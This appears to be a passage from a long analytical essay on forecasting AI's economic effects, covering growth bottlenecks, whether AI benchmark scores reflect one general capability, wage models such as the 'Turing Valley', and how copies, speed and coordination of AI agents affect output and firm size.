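Moll has also bet against explosive growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that he and Andrew Ho win unless US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three opponents, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those stakes, the opponents break even if the chance of such a year is 20%. The opponents may think the chance is higher, since money would be worth less to them after such rapid growth. Growth in the last year of the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would be almost exactly at the bet's threshold.

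### Bottlenecks without slow growth

Many people who expect explosive growth accept that bottlenecks exist. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. Potlogea and Ho report that *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation, has a bottleneck parameter of −0.65, equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.6. Growth in *GATE* still passes 30% a year once AI has automated 50–70% of tasks, and even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration. But Potlogea and Ho consider the early growth in their default simulation far too fast to be plausible. Charles Jones, in a working paper with the same title as his talk, thinks growth will accelerate only after people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

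Coey argues that AI's effects are slow in Jones and Tonetti's model partly because of what it leaves out. New ideas in the model improve machines at every task, whereas real companies would direct research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers, which could grow much faster than the human workforce, and no way for AI research to speed up further AI research in particular.

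The point about digital workers seems the strongest. The point about research is weaker than it looks. Companies have always had good reason to automate their most expensive tasks, and Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to a history that includes those efforts. They would be wrong only if AI made the hardest problems much easier to solve than they have been in the past.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes how long people will keep doing the weak-link tasks. Jones and Tonetti say that for several decades people will probably still do tasks such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. After that, energy would limit output more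 than labour would. The prediction depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade.

Some work may remain human because customers want it to. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. The economist Pascual Restrepo's test for whether such work matters for growth is whether output can keep expanding without it. He calls work "bottleneck" if it can't and "supplementary" if it can. Live theatre, for example, would be supplementary because it could stay human forever without slowing steel production. In his model of an economy with AGI, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power grows, even if people still do some supplementary work.

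### Work as people have organised it

Critics also object that task lists describe jobs as firms have arranged them for human workers, and a firm designed around machines might not need many of the same steps. *'tech economics' directory*, a page on Gwern.net, argues that companies are built around people, so they have to redesign their processes before they can benefit fully from automation.

The history of factory electrification supports this. Sytsma describes how factories in the 1880s and 1890s replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept their old layouts. US productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s, after manufacturers had rearranged their factories around the new motors. An economist who had listed the tasks in a steam-powered factory would have predicted a modest saving on power but not the assembly line.

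Jones and Tonetti can reply that they define tasks by their purpose. Farmers have always had to till the soil, whether by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, a new method makes a machine better at an existing task, so the list of tasks doesn't need a new entry. This works well if the tasks are broad. Tilling is easy to recognise whatever the method, but "manage the factory" could cover hundreds of activities, and a forecaster would struggle to say when a machine had automated it.

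The lists also leave out work that only machines can do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in car making, but only those that people could in principle perform and that carmakers already performed in 1950. Benjamin Jones likewise assumes that people can do every research task. If a power company used AI to renegotiate electricity prices with a million households every second, that work would not appear on any list of tasks to automate, because no company ever employed people to do it. Smith's "cloud laws", regularities too complex for anyone to state, would be missing for the same reason.

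Benjamin Jones points out that new tools can create new work for people. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important parts of particle physics while people's share of the important research tasks stayed high. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti add that if every task is essential, an extra task can become another weak link and reduce output. They tried a version of their model in which people invent new goods that require new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were the same. These replies are good reasons not to assume that machine-only work will produce a boom. But they don't help a forecaster estimate how large a boom it might produce, and historical data can't either, because nobody has done that work yet.

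### What determines the automated share

The most serious difficulty is that the share of tasks automated depends on what AI can do. Most of Benjamin Jones's calculations vary this share and machine productivity separately. But in a footnote he describes a simpler approach, in which machines' capabilities determine the share. Machines have some productivity at every task, even if it is close to zero, and a laboratory automates a task once the machine becomes the cheaper option.

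Suppose a laboratory has a project with ten equally important tasks and a bottleneck parameter of −1. For each dollar spent, machines do 100 times as much work as people on five tasks, a fifth as much on four, and a thousandth as much on the last. The laboratory uses machines only for the five tasks where they do more per dollar, and works 3.3 times as fast as it would with people alone.

Now suppose machines become ten times as productive at everything. They then do twice as much work per dollar as people on the four middling tasks, so the laboratory automates those too, and the speed-up rises from 3.3 to 6.3. A forecaster who held the automated share at one half would have predicted only 3.8. A further tenfold improvement raises the speed-up from 6.3 to 26. The marginal return to intelligence rises for a while because each improvement removes or loosens bottlenecks that looked fixed.

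Economists can reply that they can measure the share without a theory of intelligence. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks that divide a real project into small tasks and compare machines with people on each. His example is PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system he reports, from 2025, completed 21% of them. A company deciding what to automate this year can use such a measurement without knowing why the machine succeeds.

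A forecast for 2035 also needs an explanation, because the forecaster has to predict which tasks machines will take over next. In the example, the tenth task could be hard for machines because they reason badly about it. A forecast of general intelligence would cover that. If they instead lack an arm, or a camera in the right place, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of when somebody will install one.

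## Whether AI capabilities rise together

Separate estimates for each capability are worth making only if capabilities don't all improve together. Researchers can check this for at least some capabilities, because testers have run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks. If the models that do well at law also do well at coding and physics, one number per model summarizes most of the information in the benchmark scores, and a forecaster can extrapolate that number.

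The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. An invented example with four models and two tests can show how to extract one.

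| Model | Coding score | Law score | Coding, standardised | Law, standardised | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −2.68 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.89 |
| C | 60 | 50 | +0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.89 |
| D | 80 | 70 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +2.68 | 0 |

1. Standardise the scores. Subtract each test's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that both tests count equally.
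2. Calculate the correlation between the tests, which is 0.8 here.
3. Find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call it the first principal component. With two positively correlated tests it is always the plain sum, and with more tests a computer finds the weights.
4. Among the weighted sums that are unrelated to the first component, find the one that varies most. Here it is the difference between the two scores.

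The sum of the law and coding scores accounts for 90% of the variation, and the difference between them accounts for the other 10%. Models B and C tie on the general factor, although B is better at law and C is better at coding, so the general factor would not help a law firm choose between them.

If *k* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. Chance can also produce a large first component when there are few models. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation on same-sized tables of random numbers, and keep only the components that are larger than almost all the random ones.

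### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The steps above need a complete table, and real tables are full of gaps. Nobody runs new models on tests from 2020 that they would pass easily, or old models on tests they would fail completely. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is a capability index, meaning one number per AI model built from its scores on many benchmarks, and it can handle the gaps. It uses an S-shaped curve for each benchmark:

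expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score 27%, 50% and 73%. On an older benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 100, they would score 95%, 98% and 99%, so it would be of little use for comparing them.

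A computer picks all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the curves fit the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, because other models took some of the same tests as each of them.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and scores have no maximum. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but not necessarily equally valuable. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks a model could complete.

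Epoch also calculates indices for single fields. A model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall. But Epoch scales each field's index to match the general one, so the indices can't show whether AI as a whole is further ahead in mathematics than in software. The general index also gives a low score to a model that excels in one narrow field, and developers can inflate a model's score by training it for particular benchmarks.

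The formula gives each model a single capability number, so the index assumes that one dimension is enough. That assumption holds to the extent that the number reproduces the model's scores.

### The evidence for one dimension

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's notes on method swap the last two figures.) A model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

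In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether this extends to benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu used the public leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis as it stood on 6 July 2026. Ninety-six entries, each a model at one reasoning setting, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of them are economic: GDPval covers professional assignments, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking cover customer service with software tools.

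The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, from which the formula above gives a similar share, 81%. The second component accounted for about 8%, less than the 13% it can reach in random tables of this size. When people take cognitive tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

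Zhu then hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted models' scores on it from their averages on the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while release date and model size explained only 46%. This is a strong result for a single index, but the eleven included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have tested whether exam-style questions alone can predict performance at paid work. The study also does not compare any of the benchmarks with what firms gain from using the models.

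Models with openly available weights show a similar pattern. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined the answers of more than 4,000 such models to individual questions from six benchmarks. A single general factor predicted which held-out questions a model would get right with an accuracy of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. The general factor also rose with model size much more consistently than the raw scores did, scoring 0.97 against their 0.53 on a measure of how well that relationship held across different kinds of model.

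### The evidence for more than one

Hardy and colleagues' best-fitting models have separate factors, which suggests that a single dimension misses something. Zhu found further evidence of this by replacing the average of the eleven benchmarks with three factors. These explained 81% of the variance in the hidden economic scores, compared with 77% for the average, and reduced the typical error by about 9%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and it was almost the same when Zhu kept only one entry per model. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, so the extra structure isn't specific to paid work.

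The gain depends on the prediction method. It appears with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average, by about five times the size of the gain. The linear results probably deserve more weight, because the tree methods predicted less well to begin with and 96 entries are few for such methods. Even so, a forecaster would want firmer evidence before drawing a second curve.

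Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for only about half of the variance, much less than in Zhu's data. This may be partly because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied. They include video and visual puzzles, whereas Zhu dropped the only test with images because too few models had taken it.

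The second component was on the edge of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at computer tasks but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst looked at the weights and said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analyst took this as a sign that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that this work had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The weakness didn't last, since Alpöge later used Claude to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

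Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the general factor has been weakening. He compared models from four periods on the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
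| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers all took the same approach in 2023, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

We can learn very little from the fall from 92% to 64%, because the last period has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to test. He reshuffled the scores at random to see what chance alone would produce. In the third period, which has seven models, one reshuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such a result more often. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. Once all the leading models score above 90%, much of the remaining difference between them is noise, and correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

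His comparison of the second and third periods is better evidence. With a harder science benchmark added and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. In both periods, only the general factor was clearly larger than expected by chance. The drop is consistent with some specialisation, but a few unusual models could also have caused it.

### Comparing models with people

Human test results strengthen the case for several dimensions. Most people solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single capability scale can't fit both results, because the person or model ahead on one benchmark would have to be ahead on all of them.

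A four-axis version of Epoch's index, from August 2026, deals with this by scoring every test-taker on four abilities. The test-takers include the models and nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science exams, hard mathematics | Above all nine human groups |
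| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older quizzes | Unknown, since no recent leading model took them |

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the single-axis one. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and at first repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis. The positions in the table also date from August, and the best models have improved since.

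For an economic forecast, the comparison between AI and human workers matters more than the size of the second component among models. A hospital deciding whether AI can replace a clerk has to compare the AI with the clerk. A single index can rank AI models very well and still be a poor guide to which jobs they can do.

### Why models improve at everything at once

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

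Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether correlated test scores reflect a single general intelligence. Spearman thought of general intelligence as something like mental energy. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores would also correlate if the tests drew on different but overlapping sets of many small abilities.

In the deep world, a forecaster can expect progress even in fields that nobody is working on. In the contingent world, as Epoch AI puts it, every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for". Broad progress would then last only as long as investment did, and fields with little data or few paying customers would fall behind. Epoch's analyst sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. But developers might buy such data even if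 skills transferred well between tasks. A new benchmark for something models had never practised would be a fairer test, but it is hard to arrange because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

Release dates make it especially hard to tell whether AI has one general capability or several separate ones. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models are likewise better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own figures, since some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

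To remove the effect of model age, Krakauer and Zhu both estimated how each benchmark's scores rise with release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below that trend. In Krakauer's data, release date explained 47–72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and removing the trend cut the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu used factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variation that benchmarks share, and extracted three factors. Removing the trend cut the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on that drop runs from slightly below zero to 33 points, so its size is very uncertain. A general factor remained in both studies, meaning that models that are unusually good for their age at one kind of problem tend to be good for their age at others.

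As long as all capabilities improve together over time, a forecaster can use one curve for all of them, whatever causes the shared trend. Figures adjusted for that trend are more useful to a company choosing between two models released in the same month.

But even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that capabilities reach a useful level together, because standardising the scores removes differences in how fast they rise. If AI gained 20 points a year on a mathematics test and 2 points a year on a test of folding laundry, the correlation would be 1, but the gap would grow by 18 points a year. On Krakauer's benchmarks, scores rose by 9 points a year in general knowledge and by 34 in competition mathematics, although the two are highly correlated. A forecaster can use one capability to predict another that moves with it, but has to estimate separately how far behind the slower one is. If the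 slower one is a bottleneck, when output rises depends on when that capability reaches a useful level.

### What the benchmarks leave out

All of these figures come from tests of problem-solving. A model's score is the same whether its developer can afford to run one copy or a million. One of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests reasoning over long documents, which is part of memory, but none requires a model to remember last month's work. Epoch's wider set includes tests on videos and pictures, but someone else has already pointed the camera at the right thing, so these tests measure interpretation and leave out most of what makes sensing expensive. None of the main studies includes robots.

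The 79.4% share is therefore no evidence about whether robots or cheap replication will keep pace with reasoning. A table with columns for machine properties as well as benchmarks would show this, but nobody has compiled one.

### Uneven progress and pay

Two capabilities can improve at the same rate and still push pay in opposite directions. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) shows how this can happen in a model where work requires two kinds of knowledge. One of its examples is health care, where a patient needs both a correct diagnosis and someone who communicates well.

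Each case has a difficulty in both respects, and a worker succeeds only by being good enough at both. A person and a machine who work together can use whichever of them is better at each. In the arrangement that matters most here, machines take the cases and ask a person for help when they are stuck. Computing power is plentiful, so competition between machines' owners holds a machine's earnings down to what it could produce alone. The person gets the rest. This gives

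pay = (T − A) ÷ (c × (1 − A))

*A* is the share of cases a machine can solve alone, *T* is the share it can solve together with a person, and *c* is how much of the person's time each request for help takes. The numerator is the value the person adds to each machine's work. Dividing it by *c* × (1 − *A*) gives the total value the person adds across all the machines they can support, and they can support more machines as each needs less help.

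Suppose a nurse can handle half of all diagnoses and 80% of conversations with patients, and the two difficulties are unrelated. The machine can handle 80% of diagnoses and 40% of conversations. It can therefore solve 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases alone, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% with the nurse. Each request takes half a unit of the nurse's time. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the model.)

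| Machine's skill at diagnosis | Machine's skill at conversation | Average skill | Output of the nurse's team | One machine's earnings | Nurse's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 2.25 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.13 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Progress in diagnosis, where the machine is already ahead, raises the nurse's pay by 20%. The same amount of progress in conversation, where it is behind, cuts her pay by 15%. A capability index that averaged the two skills would be 0.65 in both cases.

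Better diagnosis lets the nurse and the machine solve cases that neither could solve before. Better conversation only lets the machine solve alone some cases that the two could already solve together, so the nurse adds less. Her team still produces 13% more than at the start because she can support more machines. But the machines' owners take more than the whole gain, so her pay falls even though productivity per worker has risen.

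If the machine keeps improving at conversation until it matches the nurse, her pay falls to 0.45. By then the roles have switched, so she takes the cases and asks the machine for help. Once the machine is better than she is at both, further progress makes it a better adviser and raises her pay, which reaches 0.70 if the machine can solve everything. This dip and recovery is the valley in the paper's title. AI that starts worse than people at everything and improves gradually will first lower labour income, and may raise it later.

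In this example, the nurse never earns less than the 0.40 she would get without AI. That is reassuring only if the model's assumptions hold. Workers are identical in the basic version, and there are always more cases to work on at the same price. A hospital with a fixed number of patients might employ fewer nurses.

Workers and the owners of machines also want different kinds of AI. A machine that was perfect at diagnosis and hopeless at conversation could do nothing alone, so it would earn nothing by itself, and the nurse would get 1.60, more than twice what she gets when the machine is perfect at both. The owners would much prefer one that was perfect at both. Ide and Talamàs find that such uneven AI is best for workers as long as people are strong enough in at least one respect. If people are weak at everything, workers do best with the most capable AI possible.

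A later version of the paper, from July 2026, qualifies the result about progress where AI is weak. Such progress is certain to reduce pay only if people and machines can combine their knowledge perfectly. Otherwise, pay could rise or fall. Merali's results with edited drafts suggest that perfect combination is a strong assumption.

Pay also depends on the number of machines. As machines need less help, each person can support more of them, and at some point there may be no spare machines left. Their owners can then demand a share of what people and machines produce together, and labour income drops suddenly. Making AI easier to work with can trigger the same drop, because it also lets each person support more machines. Plentiful computing power protects pay in this model by allowing more machines to run, so a wage forecast needs to estimate how many machines there will be as well as how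 much they will know.

A second model adds another trait, autonomy. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) let workers differ in how much they know and compare two kinds of AI with the same knowledge, one that can take on projects by itself and one that can only give advice. The autonomous AI leads to higher total output and more inequality in labour income, because it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can supervise it. The advisory AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable and reduces inequality.

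This may explain why studies of AI at work disagree about who gains. In several experiments with AI assistants, less skilled workers improved most, as the slower translators did in Merali's study. In other research, the most skilled workers benefited most. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the first group of studies mostly covered AI that helps people solve problems, while the second covered AI that takes over routine work. They propose measuring an "action quotient" for AI alongside its intelligence.

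## More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

A benchmark score describes one copy of a model. A company that wants more from AI can switch to a more skilled model, run each copy faster, or run more copies. A forecaster can combine these three into one quantity only if they affect output and pay in much the same way.

### Labour that investment can produce

Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, and radiologists can charge a premium as long as they are scarce. A hospital that wants another copy of an AI system only has to rent more chips. Smith, writing on Noahpinion, compares copying AI systems to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. A plot in central Manhattan is expensive mainly because nobody can make another one. If builders could make more plots there, the price would fall towards the cost of making them.

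Smith uses the comparison to show how much an economy could gain. It also implies that the owners of existing land, here people with rare skills, would lose. Suppose a tax specialist charges $150 an hour and a copy does an hour of equally good work for $10 of computing. Clients will then pay her about $10 an hour for that work, however long she trained. But if chips are scarce, or one company controls the only good model, the owner of the chips or the model can charge $140 an hour and keep most of the premium she used to earn.

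The economist Robin Hanson put machine labour into a growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In his model, machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because machines make people's remaining work more valuable. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while economic growth becomes ten or more times faster.

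A stripped-down version shows where the growth comes from. Let output be

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where K is capital and L is labour. If only people can supply labour, doubling capital raises output by 26%, so each extra dollar of investment adds less than the one before. If investment can produce labour too, doubling both inputs doubles output, and returns stop diminishing. The stock of machines (buildings, robots and chips) then grows at a rate of

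share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

If each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, 30% of output is reinvested in machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year, growth is 20% a year. If each dollar of machines produces only 50 cents of output, growth is 5%. Cheaper hardware therefore raises the growth rate even if AI becomes no more skilled.

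Smith forecasts milder effects than Hanson, with each person directing "an army of intelligent machines", but both could be describing the same data centre. Smith counts it as equipment for human workers, so its returns eventually diminish, whereas Hanson counts it as more workers.

Replication can also have diminishing returns in Hanson's kind of model, because some inputs, such as land and ore, are fixed. Suppose fixed inputs earn 10% of income. Multiplying all other inputs by ten then multiplies output by 7.9. In the example with 20% growth, the growth rate falls to about 14% after the stock of machines has grown tenfold, 9% after a hundredfold and 5% after a thousandfold. A very large boom is therefore still possible before growth slows. Diminishing returns are a much stronger objection if the fixed inputs have no good substitutes, because output then reaches a ceiling.

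### A hundred copies or a hundred times the speed

Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. Economists represent this loss with an exponent, λ, called the "stepping on toes" parameter. *N* researchers make N^λ times as much progress as one. If λ is one half, progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so 100 copies make 10 times as much progress as one.

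A single researcher who works 100 times as fast has nobody to duplicate. If the work never has to wait for the outside world, progress is 100 times as fast. But many projects have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a customer to reply. If waiting takes a share *w* of the original time and everything else goes *S* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/S)

With 30% waiting, a hundredfold increase in speed gives 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.007) = 3.3. Infinite speed would give 3.33.

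With λ at one half, a hundredfold increase in speed and a hundred copies are equally good when waiting takes 9% of the time. If waiting takes more than that, copies are better, provided that they can all wait at once. This requires more equipment, such as enough incubators for a hundred cultures. A fast researcher could also start other projects during the wait, but these might overlap, as the projects of several researchers do.

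Copies are also less useful when steps depend on one another. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents on networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a project has 60 equal steps and its longest chain has 12, a thousand agents can finish it at most five times as fast as one. But doubling every agent's speed halves the time in any network.

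Adding workers can even reduce the total. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* explains a formula that Neil Gunther developed for computers whose processors share memory:

C(N) = N ÷ (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

C is the group's output as a multiple of one worker's. σ measures how much the workers queue for something they share, and κ measures how much time each pair spends keeping up with each other's changes. The number of pairs grows with the square of *N*, so κ eventually matters more than σ. With σ at 0.05 and κ at 0.001 (figures chosen for illustration), 10 workers produce 6.5 times as much as one, 31 produce 9.0 times as much, and 100 produce only 6.3 times as much.

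### Estimates of the parallel-work penalty

In 1913, the French engineer Max Ringelmann published the classic measurements of people pulling on a rope alone and in groups of up to eight. Each person pulled less hard in a larger group. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) fitted a curve with an exponent of 0.55 to his data. They fitted the same type of curve to results from language models that debate a question before answering, and the exponent was 0.01 on a hard general-knowledge test and 0.13 on hard arithmetic problems.

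The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the exponent for swarms, or groups of agents working in parallel. His main result, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*, is that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives Ord's range for the exponent as 0.48 to 0.68.

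| Kind of group | Exponent | What 10 are worth | What 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate, general knowledge | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI debate, arithmetic | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| AI swarm, low estimate | 0.48 | 3.0 | 9.1 |
| People pulling a rope | 0.55 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| AI swarm, high estimate | 0.68 | 4.8 | 22.9 |
| No penalty | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The last two columns simply apply the exponents, and for the rope they go beyond Ringelmann's largest group.

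The debate figures are low partly because every agent works on the same question, so there is little work to divide. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted a second formula, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how much the agents' contributions overlap. It has the same form as Gunther's formula with κ set to zero. On general knowledge ρ is 0.85, so even an unlimited number of debaters would be worth less than 1.2 agents.

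The swarm figures are more useful for forecasting because swarms can divide the work. But Ord compares a swarm with one agent that reasons for longer, and longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. A swarm equivalent to five agents by this measure therefore may not produce five times as much of what customers buy. The exponents also depend on the task and on how the agents organise themselves, so it would be risky to use 0.5 as a fixed value in a growth model.

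According to Clark, Ord had hoped for a lower exponent because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. His concern is about AI research, where a tenfold increase in copies could help produce the next tenfold increase, even if it only tripled the speed of progress.

### Skill, coordination and the size of firms

*Organizing Intelligence* bases a model of firms on the difference between skill and coordination. One of its authors, Shane Legg, helped write the definition of intelligence as a single ability to achieve goals. The new paper keeps that definition but models each person or machine as having several skills and a separate capability for coordination.

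In an example from Imas and colleagues, fourteen people make a product that needs both coding and writing. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the reverse, and two coordinators have 1 at both. The coordinators score 0.97 on coordination and everyone else scores 0.75. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is the two-input production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It lets a team of people outperform an AI system that is better than the team's average member.

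Output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

L · e^(1.75·m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is competence and y is average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last term is the balance between what workers gain from building on colleagues' work and the attention that colleagues take up. If y is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows, so output per worker peaks at 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1 workers, which is 6 when y is 0.75 and 34 when y is 0.95.

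L doesn't appear in the expression for the best size. Greater skill multiplies output per worker by the same factor in a firm of any size, so it gives nobody a reason to build a larger one. Coordination is an exponent, which matters more the larger the firm is. Putting numbers into the formula shows the difference:

| Competence and coordination | Output per worker, 7 workers | 70 workers | 700 workers |
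|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0.75 | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| 10 and 0.75 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 11.2 |
| 5 and 0.95 | 20.8 | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| 5 and 1.05 | 25.7 | 34.7 | 39.8 |

In a firm of seven, doubling competence is worth more than either improvement in coordination, but in a firm of 700 it is worth less than either. When coordination is above 1, which Imas and colleagues call "supercooperative", output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and only the size of the market limits the firm.

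The model then adds AI to the economy. Running one copy costs 1, and a person who stays out of work gets 0.25. Firms can sell in a deep market, where any amount sells at the same price, or in a niche market, which can absorb only a limited amount.

| Economy | Best firm size | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 6 | 1.49 | – |
| Coders and writers | 6 | 4.13 | – |
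| Coordinators added | 7 | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI with average human skill and coordination | about 7 for AI firms | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI with superhuman skill, same coordination | about 7 for AI firms | 0.39 | 0.48 |

AI that only matches the average person cuts specialists' pay by 30%, even though everyone keeps their job and human teams still produce far more per worker. Seven copies working together produce about 4.9 units each, so a unit costs about 0.20 to make. Firms keep adding copies until the price falls from 0.30 to that cost, and human teams have to sell at the same price. This manufactured-land effect does not require superhuman ability. Specialists can still buy about as much of their own product as before, but less of everything else.

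When the copies have superhuman skill, the pay ranking of human workers reverses. Specialists lose 91% of their pay and move to the niche market. Coordinators would still score lowest on a test of individual skill, but they lose 80% and end up earning more than specialists, because adding a coordinator to a team of very productive copies makes every copy more productive.

Better AI coordination threatens coordinators instead. If AI's skills stay modest but its coordination rises above 1, a single AI firm takes over the deep market. All the specialists still have work in the niche market, but some coordinators lose their jobs, so coordinators' wages fall to the 0.25 they could get without working. To predict which group is at risk, a forecaster has to know which AI capability improved.

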